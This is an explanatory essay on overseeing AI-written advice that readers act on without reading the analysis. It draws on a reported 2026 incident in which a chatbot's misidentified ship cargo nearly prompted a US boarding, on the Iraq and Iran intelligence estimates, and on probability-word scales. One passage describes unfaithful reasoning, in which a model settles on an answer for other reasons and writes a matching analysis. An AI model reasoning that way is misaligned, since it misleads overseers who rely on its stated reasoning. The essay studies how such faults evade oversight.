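# Overseeing AI advice when humans read conclusions but not the reasoning behind them

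## Acting on an AI's conclusion without reading its analysis

Written advice usually states a conclusion near the top and gives the supporting evidence and reasoning below it. Readers who are short of time often stop after the conclusion. People did this long before AI. Ministers, managers and doctors have always relied on summaries written by others, and this mostly serves them well, since nobody can read everything. But when the conclusion goes further than the reasoning supports, or the reasoning itself is wrong, someone who has read only the conclusion cannot tell, because it is worded just as confidently. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make this problem worse because they can produce a polished report in minutes, even when their answer is wrong.

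*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. According to that report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air, according to the CNN passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Only just before the operation did officials investigate further and find that an analyst had produced the report with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

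The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, had used AI twice, according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The analyst first asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined publicly available information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other emissions, and reached a conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then had AI turn that conclusion into a standard intelligence report. Schuler writes that the familiar layout apparently made flawed work look like a conventional intelligence product. Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

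This account rests on four anonymous sources. A Defense Department official told Ornedo (2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports. CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying, and it remains unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

Intelligence agencies are giving AI a larger part in writing reports. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. Ellis also described AI "coworkers" that would leave the thinking to analysts but would "help draft key judgments" and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards.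 Key judgments are the opening section of a US intelligence estimate and contain its main conclusions, so AI would help write the part that a hurried reader is most likely to see. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that Ellis expects these tools in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Semafor describes the first report as the work of AI alone, but in Government Executive's account Ellis said only that the agency had used AI to generate it.

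### Mismatches and shared errors

Three terms help distinguish the possible faults. The analysis is the evidence, assumptions and steps that an adviser presents in support of a conclusion. The bottom line is the conclusion or recommendation that the adviser expects a reader to act on, and it usually comes first. The overseer is the person responsible for accepting, questioning or rejecting the advice. In the ship case, the overseers were the commanders and officials who received the report.

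A mismatch is a gap between the bottom line and what a careful reader would conclude from the analysis alone. One can test for this by giving such a reader the analysis without the bottom line, asking what follows from it, and comparing the answer with the bottom line. The test doesn't require knowing whether the bottom line is true, so a bottom line can fail it and still be true by luck.

A shared error is a mistake in the analysis that the conclusion repeats. The test doesn't detect such an error because the analysis and the conclusion agree, even though both are wrong.

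Mismatches come in five kinds, and one document can contain several of them.

| Kind of mismatch | What the analysis supports | Bottom line |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite direction | Supplier A beat supplier B on price, speed and defects | "Choose supplier B" |
| Excess strength | One unconfirmed source reports merger talks | "The two firms will merge" |
| Excess scope | A drug lowered blood pressure in men under 50 | "The drug lowers blood pressure in adults" |
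| Omitted dissent or exception | The bridge can carry lorries, except in hard frost | "The bridge can carry lorries" |
| Conclusion that does not depend on the analysis | A history of the town's two schools, with no reason to prefer either | "Close the north school" |

The best-known precedent for a conclusion stated too strongly is the 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons, whose key judgments were firmer than the underlying intelligence supported. An omitted exception may be harder to suspect, because the conclusion can be true in most cases and its wording gives no hint of the exception. A similar omission occurred before a missile strike on an Iranian school that killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting, says investigators found that an intelligence analyst's note identifying the site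 as a school had gone unheeded and that military systems did not exchange information. If the note sat in a separate system and was never part of the advice, the strike was a failure to share information and not strictly a mismatch between conclusion and analysis, though the people who made the decision still lacked the exception.

In the school-closure example, readers can easily see that the conclusion does not depend on the analysis, because a history of two schools gives no grounds for closing one. In other cases, no reader could see this from the text. A language model may settle on an answer for some other reason and then write a consistent analysis that leads to it, which researchers call unfaithful reasoning. To detect this, someone would have to change the evidence and check whether the conclusion changes.

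### A worked example: delivery by March

Suppose an AI system writes a memo on whether a hospital's new scanner will arrive by March. In the analysis, delivery needs three things. The factory must finish the scanner on time, with a chance of 0.8. If it does, the scanner must clear customs in time, with a chance of 0.7. If both of those happen, a specialist haulier must have a vehicle free, with a chance of 0.6. The chance that all three happen is the product:

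0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336, or about 0.34.

Yet the bottom line reads "delivery by March is likely".

Multiplying the three figures does not assume that the events are independent, because each figure is the chance of one event given that the earlier ones have happened. If delivery also needs something the memo leaves out, such as a finished room for the scanner, the true chance is lower than 0.34. On official probability scales, "likely" means a chance above one half. The memo's own figures imply the opposite, since they make a missed deadline about twice as probable as a delivery.

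This mistake is easy to make in good faith. Each condition is more likely than not, and the three figures average 0.7, so a reader skimming the list sees only favourable numbers. But the plan needs all three conditions to hold, and three equal chances would each have to be about 0.79 for their product to reach even odds. The analysis contains no false statement, but if its author has left out the multiplication, the overseer must think to do it.

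An administrator who reads only the word "likely" in the conclusion books patients for March. The analysis shows that the delivery will probably not arrive in time, and which steps would improve its chances. A guaranteed slot at the factory would raise the chance of delivery to 0.42, guaranteed customs clearance to 0.48, and a guaranteed vehicle to 0.56. Booking the haulier is therefore the only one of these steps that would by itself make delivery more likely than not, which a reader could not learn from the conclusion alone.

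### How often would an overseer catch it?

A simple model of oversight has two factors. An overseer catches a fault only if they open the analysis and then notice the fault once there:

chance of a catch = chance of opening the analysis × chance of noticing the fault, once the analysis is open.

If one overseer in ten opens the analysis, and three in ten of those notice the fault, the chance of catching it is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%. Out of a hundred memos like the one about the scanner, ninety-seven would go through. These inputs are illustrative, not measured, but each factor limits how much improving the other can help. Training everyone who reads the analysis to notice the fault every time would raise the catch rate only to 10%, and requiring every overseer to open the analysis would raise it to 30% at best.

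Even the 30% is probably too high. People who choose to open an analysis are likely to be more suspicious or more expert, so colleagues who open it only because a rule requires it may notice less. If twenty people each had an independent 3% chance of catching the fault, there would be about a 46% chance that at least one of them caught it. Adding readers therefore helps, but less than this calculation suggests, because each may assume that somebody else has checked, and all of them see the same reassuring layout.

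The model also covers only whether an overseer notices a fault, and people do not always act on what they notice. Researchers at the Wharton business school found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong, according to Defense One (2026). The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Less checking would lower both factors in the model. If overseers rely on answers they know are wrong, spotting a fault would not reliably stop the decision, so even 3% would overstate the protection. The model does not count false alarms either. An overseer who challenged every memo would catch every mismatch but would delay every sound memo.

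In the ship case, someone did check the basis for the report's claim, and the two factors help explain the timing. While the report was one ordinary-looking document among many, nobody had a special reason to examine it closely. The imminent boarding of a Chinese vessel gave people a reason. High stakes probably make such checks more likely, but most advice leads to nothing as conspicuous as aircraft in the air. One caught error is also weak evidence of how often errors are caught, since those that nobody notices do not reach the newspapers. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that CNN's sources said similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community and warned that pressure for speed could lead analysts to accept an AI's conclusions without enough verification.

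### Which kind of error was the ship report?

Reading the analysis protects an overseer only against faults visible in it. If the three chances in the delivery memo were instead 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9, their product would be about 0.81, and "delivery by March is likely" would follow. But if the factory went bankrupt last week and the AI system used old information, the memo would be consistent but wrong. An overseer could read every such memo, check the multiplication correctly and still approve this one, because the analysis and the conclusion contain the same mistake and someone has to contact the factory to find it.

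The reporting on the ship suggests a shared error of this sort. According to CNN's sources, the chatbot misidentified the cargo before the analyst had AI write up the finding. If the finished report set out the chatbot's reading of the intelligence and then drew the conclusion it implied, a commander who studied every line would have found nothing wrong.

The published facts also fit other explanations. The chatbot may have offered nuclear components as one possibility among several, and the formatting step may have kept that caution in the body of the report but dropped it from the headline finding. The headline finding would then have been stronger than the analysis supported, and a careful reader could have caught the mismatch. Or the report may have contained almost no analysis, only a claim in an official layout, in which case the missing support was the warning sign.

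How the officials found the fault would help to decide between these versions, but the accounts differ slightly. According to Schuler, they took a closer look at the underlying intelligence, which suggests that they had to go outside the report to see the problem. In the CNN text that Slashdot reproduces, they looked more closely at the report itself and found that AI had helped to generate it. They may have seen a flaw in the report, or learning that a chatbot was involved may have sent them back to the sources. If the manifest and the intercepts count as part of the analysis, the case is a mismatch, since those sources evidently did not support the claim. But the definition used here covers only the visible body of the advice, so a shared error still seems more likely.

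Comparing the chatbot's original answer with the finished report would probably settle it, but neither is public. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general, the government's internal investigators, to have unrestricted access to examine the incident. In their letter, they call for professional standards strong enough to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". That demand covers errors that appear in both a report's conclusions and its contents, as well as mismatches between the two, so an agency could not meet it just by comparing them. For a report like the one on the Chinese ship, someone would have to check the manifest before the report went out.

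## What decision-makers read in an intelligence report

Checks before release matter most when a report's readers are unlikely to check it themselves. Intelligence agencies have long suspected that their readers are unlikely to do so. The fullest evidence comes from the October 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons, because a Senate committee later compared its versions sentence by sentence and reporters tried to find out who had read what.

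### The layers of a finished report

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is a formal assessment that the US intelligence agencies agree on. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), a senior officer first settles the questions, an analyst writes a draft, and specialists from each agency argue over it. An agency that cannot persuade the others may add a dissenting footnote. The agency heads then approve the text. The process typically takes three to six months.

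The report opens with the key judgments, a few pages of main conclusions. The body gives the evidence and reasoning, and the footnotes and annexes contain definitions, methods and much of the dissent. According to National Journal, the president may also get his own one-page summary of the conclusions the agencies consider most important.

Even a title can contain a conclusion. The 2002 estimate was titled *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, and its chapter on biological weapons was headed "Larger Than Before". In July 2003, with no weapons found, a reporter asked a senior official whether the administration was backing away from its claims about them. The official began by citing the estimate's title, according to the White House transcript, *Senior Administration Official Holds Background Briefing on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003).

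Intelligence agencies design their reports for officials who may read only the first page. The CIA teaches new analysts to put "the bottom line up front", and the Defense Intelligence Agency lists a clear, upfront bottom line among the critical features of a good product (Riehle, 2025, *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*).

### How far down officials read

Brian Katz has worked on both the intelligence and the policy side of the US government. His *Policy and You* (Katz, 2019) describes an analyst waiting for reactions to a paper that took weeks to write. Most of its intended readers were in meetings and only glanced at the morning's book of reports. A few scanned the topic sentences for the gist, and others skipped the paper. They gave it "only a minute". *Intelligence and You* (Katz, 2018) describes a mid-level policy official who has cancelled more morning briefings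 than he has held and whose safe is overflowing with unopened books of intelligence. Katz says he has seen such scenes at first hand, but they are comic composites, and he gives no figures for how often they happen.

The CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014), an annotated collection of articles from some fifty years of the agency's journal, also describes readers who are short of time and prefer a spoken briefing or a short item to a long paper. It cites dozens of recent interviews with former policymakers as support. Such interviews record what officials remember and prefer, which may differ from what they did with a particular report.

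Agencies try to collect data on how their reports are used. They attach feedback forms, but few readers return them, and those who do tend to be either very pleased or very annoyed. Briefers watch how senior officials react. Annual surveys ask whether products were useful, timely and well sourced; in the 2015 survey, only 15% of respondents had seen anything from the Office of Naval Intelligence. These methods can show that someone received a report, but not how much of it they read. Riehle, a former intelligence analyst, once saw an operation follow closely from a paper he had written and never learned whether the paper had prompted it.

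Most of what is known about officials' reading habits is anecdote, though it comes from people well placed to observe them. One analyst at the State Department's intelligence bureau (INR), also speaking from impression, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that many readers go no further than the key judgments. Officials who read a report may still not use it. A 1990 estimate correctly forecast that Yugoslavia would break up within about a year, but it had little effect on US policy, partly because two senior officials thought they knew the country better than the analysts did.

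### Three versions of the Iraq estimate

In September 2002, shortly before a vote on war, senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies produced one in about three weeks, largely by reusing text from earlier papers, and skipped the usual reviews by colleagues and outside experts. They approved it on 1 October, and three days later the CIA published an unclassified white paper. The material existed in three versions: a classified body of roughly ninety pages, the key judgments at its front, and the white paper, which was all the public could read.

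The Senate Intelligence Committee traced individual judgments through these versions. Two on chemical weapons show what happened.

| Version | Whether Iraq has chemical weapons | Size of the stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Classified body | No sentence states this outright; the text assesses production and stocks separately | Notes the lack of specific information; a footnote explains how analysts reached their range |
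| Key judgments | "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" | "Although we have little specific information", probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly as much as 500 |
| White paper | The same sentence, unchanged | "Probably" a few hundred tonnes, with no warning about the lack of information |

The key judgments stated more firmly than the body that Iraq had chemical weapons. The body put the likely stockpile at 100 tonnes or more, which implied that Iraq probably had them, and the officer in charge of the chemical section said he had meant the sentence in the key judgments to sum up the main text. But "has" is stronger than "probably has", and analysts from several agencies told the committee that "we judge that Baghdad has chemical weapons" would have been closer to their view. A careful reader of the body could have found this overstatement.

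The warning about the stockpile survived one step longer. The key judgments included it but did not refer readers to the footnote that explained the figures. The white paper then left out the warning.

They also deleted "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). One classified sentence began "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" and named four chemical agents. In the white paper, Baghdad "has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents, probably including" the same four. The "probably" applies only to which agents Iraq was making, so the sentence no longer expresses doubt about whether Iraq was making any.

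The officer responsible for the white paper told the committee that he had asked his drafters to avoid "we" purely for style. He didn't know whether the paper would be published under the agencies' name or simply as a government document, in which case it would be unclear who "we" were. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it obvious that everything beneath it was a judgment. This may well be true, but it doesn't fully explain why the paper left out the uncertainty, because drafters can express doubt without using "we". The agencies' 1998 white paper on Iraq's weapons used the word only once and still expressed doubt with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

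The white paper was not a straightforward summary of the estimate either, since its drafting began in May 2002, months before anyone in Congress asked for an estimate. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points to a surviving draft from July. Officials later decided that the white paper's summary was weak and put declassified key judgments from the new estimate at the front.

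Dissents also became less clear between the classified text and the white paper. Iraq had been trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and the agencies disagreed about whether it wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, or for ordinary rockets. The classified text attributed the centrifuge view to "most agencies" and noted the Energy Department's disagreement in brackets. Of the four agencies that analyse intelligence from every kind of source, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency held the centrifuge view, while Energy and INR did not. The majority came from counting two more agencies that mainly collect intelligence. In the white paper, "most intelligence specialists" favoured centrifuges and "some" did not, so readers could not know that the doubters included the government's own nuclear experts. Officials told the committee that they avoid publishing disagreements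 between agencies because doing so could give the other country a cover story.

The white paper went further on Iraq's small drones. The classified estimate linked them to biological weapons, but in a footnote Air Force intelligence, the lead agency for technical analysis of drones, objected that their size suggested they were for reconnaissance. The white paper left out the objection and attributed the biological weapons link to "most analysts".

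Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said that the changes "broke all in one direction, toward a more dangerous scenario", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. His best evidence was that somebody had added "potentially against the U.S. homeland" to a sentence about Iraq's ability to deliver biological weapons. A committee aide said that neither the CIA's director nor the official who oversaw the estimate could explain who had added it.

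"All" is too strong, however. The Carnegie Endowment also lists alarming claims that the white paper's drafters removed, including that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents and that it had added much of its chemical stockpile in the past year. The more serious loss may have been the agencies' judgments about Saddam Hussein's intentions. In the classified version, the agencies judged him unlikely to attack the United States or share such weapons with al-Qaeda unless he feared for his regime, and they rated their confidence in these judgments as low. The drafters left out both the judgments and the ratings because their brief covered only what Iraq possessed and because they did not want to tell Saddam what they thought he was thinking. But anyone deciding whether to support an invasion needed to know that the agencies most expected him to use the weapons if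 Iraq was invaded.

### Who read past the summary

Members of Congress could read the classified estimate before they voted. Jackson's *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, published by the fact-checking project FactCheck.org, gives two counts of how many did. In 2004 the Washington Post reported that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read it, according to several congressional aides who guarded the classified copies. In 2007 the newspaper The Hill asked the senators themselves, and 22 of those who had been in office in 2002 said they had read the whole report.

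The aides' figure is probably more accurate. They were responsible for the documents and had no votes to defend. The senators answered after the war had gone badly, when few would have wanted to admit to skipping the report, and Jackson suspects that the higher figure is inflated for this reason. The aides were anonymous, though, and could have missed a reader. On either count, at least three-quarters of the Senate voted without reading past the five-page summary. Hillary Clinton, John Edwards and John McCain, who all voted for the war, were among those who later admitted this.

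In the July 2003 White House briefing, reporters asked how President George W. Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, could have been unaware of doubts about one of the claims. The official replied, "They did not read footnotes in a 90-page document." The official also doubted that Bush had read every word of the estimate, but said Bush had discussed its contents with intelligence officials many times.

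People who read only summaries can still learn of some dissent. According to National Journal (2006), Rice and other officials said that Bush had not known of the disagreement over the aluminium tubes when he made claims about them. Yet his one-page summary stated that the Energy and State departments dissented. It included more on that question than the much longer white paper released to the public.

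The claim the reporters were asking about appeared deep in the body of the estimate, on page 25, where analysts had written that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore" in Africa. They did not make this a key judgment. INR called such reports "highly dubious", but its objection appeared in an annex on page 84, at the end of a passage mostly about the tubes. Speechwriters preparing the State of the Union address took the uranium claim from the estimate, and in January 2003 Bush repeated it to Congress, citing the British government as the source. So at least one person at the White House had read well past the key judgments, but this didn't help, because the objection was some sixty pages away from the claim.

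### What a full reading would have revealed

John McLaughlin, then acting director of central intelligence, conceded in 2004 that the key judgments lacked adequate qualification. But he argued that "anyone who read this document from cover to cover" would have found plenty of material for serious debate (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). The experience of Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Intelligence Committee in 2002, supports him. Graham urged his colleagues to read the whole report and said that reading it had led him to vote against the war.

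Jackson doubts that many others would have followed Graham. The declassified parts show that even the State Department's sceptics believed Iraq was making at least a limited effort to obtain nuclear weapons. The other agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was likely to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. Graham may also have been readier than most to find reasons for doubt, since few of his colleagues took the trouble to look.

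Reading the full report would have helped more on some subjects than on others. On the nuclear programme and the drones, specialists had put their objections in writing, and a patient reader would have found them. On chemical weapons no agency dissented, and the worst fault was in reasoning that the text did not show. Images from spring 2002 showed a tanker truck at an Iraqi ammunition site. Analysts thought it might be a decontamination vehicle and inferred that Iraq was moving chemical munitions. They then reasoned that if Iraq was moving them, it must have made them recently, and largely for that reason they raised the top of their stockpile estimate from 100 tonnes to 500. A State Department analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the same kind of truck carries water for fighting fires.

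As with the scanner's delivery, the chances multiply. If each of the three inferences (that the truck was there for decontamination, that the cargo was chemical, and that the weapons were new) had an 80% chance of being right given the one before it, the chance that all three were right would be about 51%. The estimate did not state that its conclusion rested on this chain. A senator who read all ninety pages would have found the same error at greater length. The committee found many shared errors like this one. Most of the major key judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it.

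Several analysts wished they had had time to correct the wording, but many also said their main conclusions would have stayed the same. The committee agreed that the short deadline had not caused the fundamental flaws.

### The Iran estimate of 2007 and its footnote

Five years later another estimate caused trouble, although no one had deleted a caveat. In December 2007 the agencies released key judgments on Iran, which began by stating with high confidence that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". A footnote defined the programme as work on designing and building a weapon, along with any secret conversion and enrichment of uranium. It excluded the enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian and was openly continuing.

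The exclusion mattered because enriched uranium can become the core of a bomb, and obtaining enough of it is usually the hardest step. But many readers took "nuclear weapons program" in its everyday sense. Journalists reported that Iran had stopped its work on nuclear arms, and Iran's president declared a victory. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the estimate had tied his hands on military action. In February 2008 Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told senators that he would have worded the estimate differently and that the part of the program Iran had halted was perhaps the least significant.

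Nobody counted how many readers saw the footnote, so we cannot tell from this case whether they missed it or read it and forgot it. The second half of the opening sentence warned that Iran was at least keeping its options open, but it drew much less attention than the first. The definition was correct, complete and on the same page as the claim, but readers could easily make sense of the claim without it.

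Other sentences in the estimate left readers unsure whether they were reading a fact or a forecast. Wheaton's *Looking at the Fine Print* singles out the judgment that Iran "will not be technically capable" of producing enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015, which carried high confidence but no stated likelihood. Wheaton also recalls a student's thesis that checked some forty years of estimates against events. Statements with a word of probability proved right about 75% of the time, while those worded as certainties, which are the most quotable, proved right about 50% of the time. He gives these figures from memory.

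### Why correct detail may not repair a wrong gist

Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, offers an explanation for these readings. According to the theory, people store two representations of what they read. The verbatim representation contains the exact words and numbers, and it fades quickly. The gist is the bottom-line meaning, often as simple as "some" or "none". It lasts longer, and people prefer to rely on it when they make decisions.

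The classic demonstration uses a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option. But when the same programmes are described by how many people die, the choice is between 400 certain deaths and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Most people then choose the gamble, although both programmes save 200 people on average. According to fuzzy-trace theory, this happens because people compare gists, so saving some people seems better than perhaps saving none, while perhaps losing nobody seems better than losing some.

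Experimenters have tested this explanation by leaving out parts of the gamble. The effect weakens when they mention only the one-third chance of saving 600, which removes the contrast between "some" and "none". It returns when they mention only the two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Because the numbers are equivalent in every version, these changes are hard to explain if people are simply calculating. Expertise does not remove the bias. Reyna and three colleagues found in 2014 that US intelligence agents showed a larger bias on such problems than college students did.

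"Baghdad has chemical weapons" is already a gist, while "We have little specific information on the stockpile" is a detail about the evidence that gives the reader no rival picture of Iraq. People can hold a detail and a gist that conflict without noticing, so a senator could remember that the Energy Department had objected to something about tubes and still believe that Iraq was building a bomb. Similarly, people who were shown corrections of a candidate's false claims in a study by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues came to hold more accurate factual beliefs, but their opinion of the candidate hardly changed.

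The theory suggests that a correction works better if it supplies a different gist. In the case of the aluminium tubes, similar tubes failed in tests at between 96,000 and 100,100 revolutions per minute, and a centrifuge would have run at about 90,000. A layman might conclude from those figures that the tubes were strong enough. One expert conveyed the opposite by pointing out that briefly revving a car to 6,500 revolutions per minute doesn't prove that it can cross the country at that speed. Someone who heard that would remember that the tubes would not last, even if they forgot the numbers.

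The evidence for applying this theory to intelligence reports is indirect. Participants in laboratory studies work on problems that take a minute or two, and they have no staff, briefers or stake in the outcome. No experiment has given officials a real intelligence estimate with a wrong main conclusion and then tried to correct the error. The Iraq and Iran cases fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that busy people never read as far as the details.

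### The case for reading only the conclusion

The officials who stopped at the summary have a good defence. Governments employ analysts so that other people needn't do the analysis, and a reader who checked everything wouldn't need them. The official at the 2003 briefing made much the same point: "The President of the United States is not a fact-checker." Bush had advisers whose job was to know the material, and they had their own staff. Reading more can even make decisions worse. Katz warns policymakers not to "play analyst", because someone who seizes on one vivid raw report can jump to a terrible conclusion that a specialist would have avoided.

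A rough calculation shows how far this defence reaches. Reading the analysis is worthwhile if

chance of a serious mismatch × chance of noticing it × cost of acting on it > cost of reading.

Suppose that one report in a hundred has a serious mismatch and that a reader would notice three in ten of these. Reading the analysis would then catch a serious mismatch about once in every 333 reports. If each reading takes three hours, that is about a thousand hours of reading per catch, so reading is worthwhile only if the mistake would do at least a thousand hours' worth of damage. Few reports in a morning's stack will meet that test, so it is sensible to skip the analysis in most of them, but a report informing a decision to go to war meets it easily. A single senator might argue that one vote in a hundred is unlikely to change the result, but if all hundred reasoned that way, nobody would read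 the report.

Even where delegation makes sense, a reader who sees only the summary should reach the same decision as one who has read everything. This is a stricter test than accuracy. The summary was accurate in saying that "some" specialists doubted the purpose of the tubes, but a reader who knew that they included the Energy Department might have weighed the claim differently. The summary's main sentence also has to express any doubt that matters, because readers will remember the gist longer than a qualification placed elsewhere. A pointer to further reading is a weak substitute. The first paragraph of the Iraq key judgments referred readers to INR's alternative view of the nuclear programme, but this had little effect on the debate.

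Readers also need a reason to trust the summary, which the summary itself cannot provide. Katz suggests that policymakers learn from analysts how they reach their conclusions, without redoing the work. Officials can then learn which kinds of judgment deserve suspicion, but someone still has to compare each conclusion with its support. In the system that produced the Iraq estimate, this was not always done. CIA training officials told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the manager who approves a report often has not looked at the raw intelligence, and that senior analysts' work is frequently edited without a review of its substance. In such cases, the manager's approval gave officials no independent check on the analyst's judgment.

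## How people interpret probability words

An overseer who compares a conclusion with its support has to know what both mean. This is difficult when they contain verbal probabilities, which are words or phrases such as "likely" or "a fair chance" that express likelihood without a number. People who agree on the wording of a sentence can still take these phrases to mean widely different odds.

Sherman Kent, one of the founders of US intelligence analysis, discovered by accident in 1951 how differently people interpret the same probability phrase. The CIA board on which he served had issued an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed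 much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had approved the text together, what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from about 20% to about 80%, as he recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*.

At 20%, a government might reasonably do little more than keep watch, but at 80% it would want to prepare for a war. The board members had agreed on a phrase without noticing that they disagreed about what it meant.

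Ten years later a similar phrase reached President John F. Kennedy. In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and bring down Fidel Castro. Their memorandum gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success". Brigadier General David Gray, who led the review, later said he had meant about 30%, though some accounts give his odds as three to one against. Either way, he thought the plan would probably fail. The invasion went ahead at the Bay of Pigs in April and collapsed within three days. It is hard to say how much the phrase mattered, because Kennedy also had more hopeful advice from the CIA, and the landing site changed after the review. But he could have taken "fair" to mean "good", since the memorandum gave no odds.

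### The US and UK scales

Kent proposed tying each phrase to a range of numbers, so that "probably not", for instance, would mean 30%, give or take ten points. Many of his colleagues disliked the idea, but intelligence agencies now do something similar. The US ranges come from Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to the official web page *IC Analytic Standards*. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the equivalent British scale, the Probability Yardstick.

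| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
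| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The memo on the hospital scanner implied a 34% chance of delivery by March. That is "unlikely" on both scales, though it is near the top of the British band, which ends at about 35%. Kent would have written "probably not". The United Nations' climate panel uses "unlikely" only for chances below 33%, so 34% narrowly misses it. Under a proposal in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, anything from 30% to 50% would be "possible", which sounds much more hopeful.

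The two official scales can also assign different words to the same estimate. A guaranteed slot at the factory would raise the scanner's chance of arriving on time to 42%. An American analyst would still have to call on-time delivery "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it "a realistic possibility". An administrator who read the British version might well keep the March bookings.

The British bands have gaps between them, unlike the American ones. No term covers an exact 50% chance, because "realistic possibility" stops just short of it and "likely" starts at about 55%. The other gaps probably do little harm, since few analysts can tell a 36% chance from a 39% one. A more serious weakness of both scales is that they work only if the reader knows them. A newcomer couldn't tell from the phrase "realistic possibility" that it officially means less likely than not.

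### Whether readers follow the scales

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, in *Verbal probabilities* (2019), tested whether the US scale brings readers closer to the intended meaning. They recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, and showed each person eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's writers meant in each sentence.

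The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four formats. One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the full table of ranges, and a third could hover over the word to see its range. The fourth group saw the range in brackets right after the word, as in "likely (55–80%)".

The researchers scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official range by the total span of the two. Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, and the official range is 5–20%. The ranges overlap by 10 percentage points and together span 19, so the score is 10 ÷ 19, or about 53%.

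Mandel and Irwin, in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021), thought this scoring too harsh. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% has understood the US scale, yet scores only 60% because the official range is wider. They rescored the same data by the share of each reader's range that fell inside the official one, which would give this reader 100%.

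| Format | Overlap as first scored | Overlap as Mandel and Irwin scored it | Best estimates inside the official range, as first scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The gentler method raises the scores but doesn't change the pattern. A separate table of definitions, which is what agencies normally provide, helps only a little, partly because people don't look at it. Only 47% of the group with the link clicked it, and those who did opened the table for about two sentences out of eight. Wintle and colleagues describe earlier work on climate reports in which readers opened such a table about one time in eight. Even among people in the link group who used the table at least once, overlap under the original scoring was only 44%.

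Readers had the most trouble with "unlikely", the word that fits the scanner memo. In Mandel and Irwin's data, 55% of best estimates for it fell inside the official range, compared with 71% for "likely". Readers also disagreed more about what negative words meant. This matters for warnings because a writer who wants to say that something probably won't happen has to use the words that readers understand least consistently.

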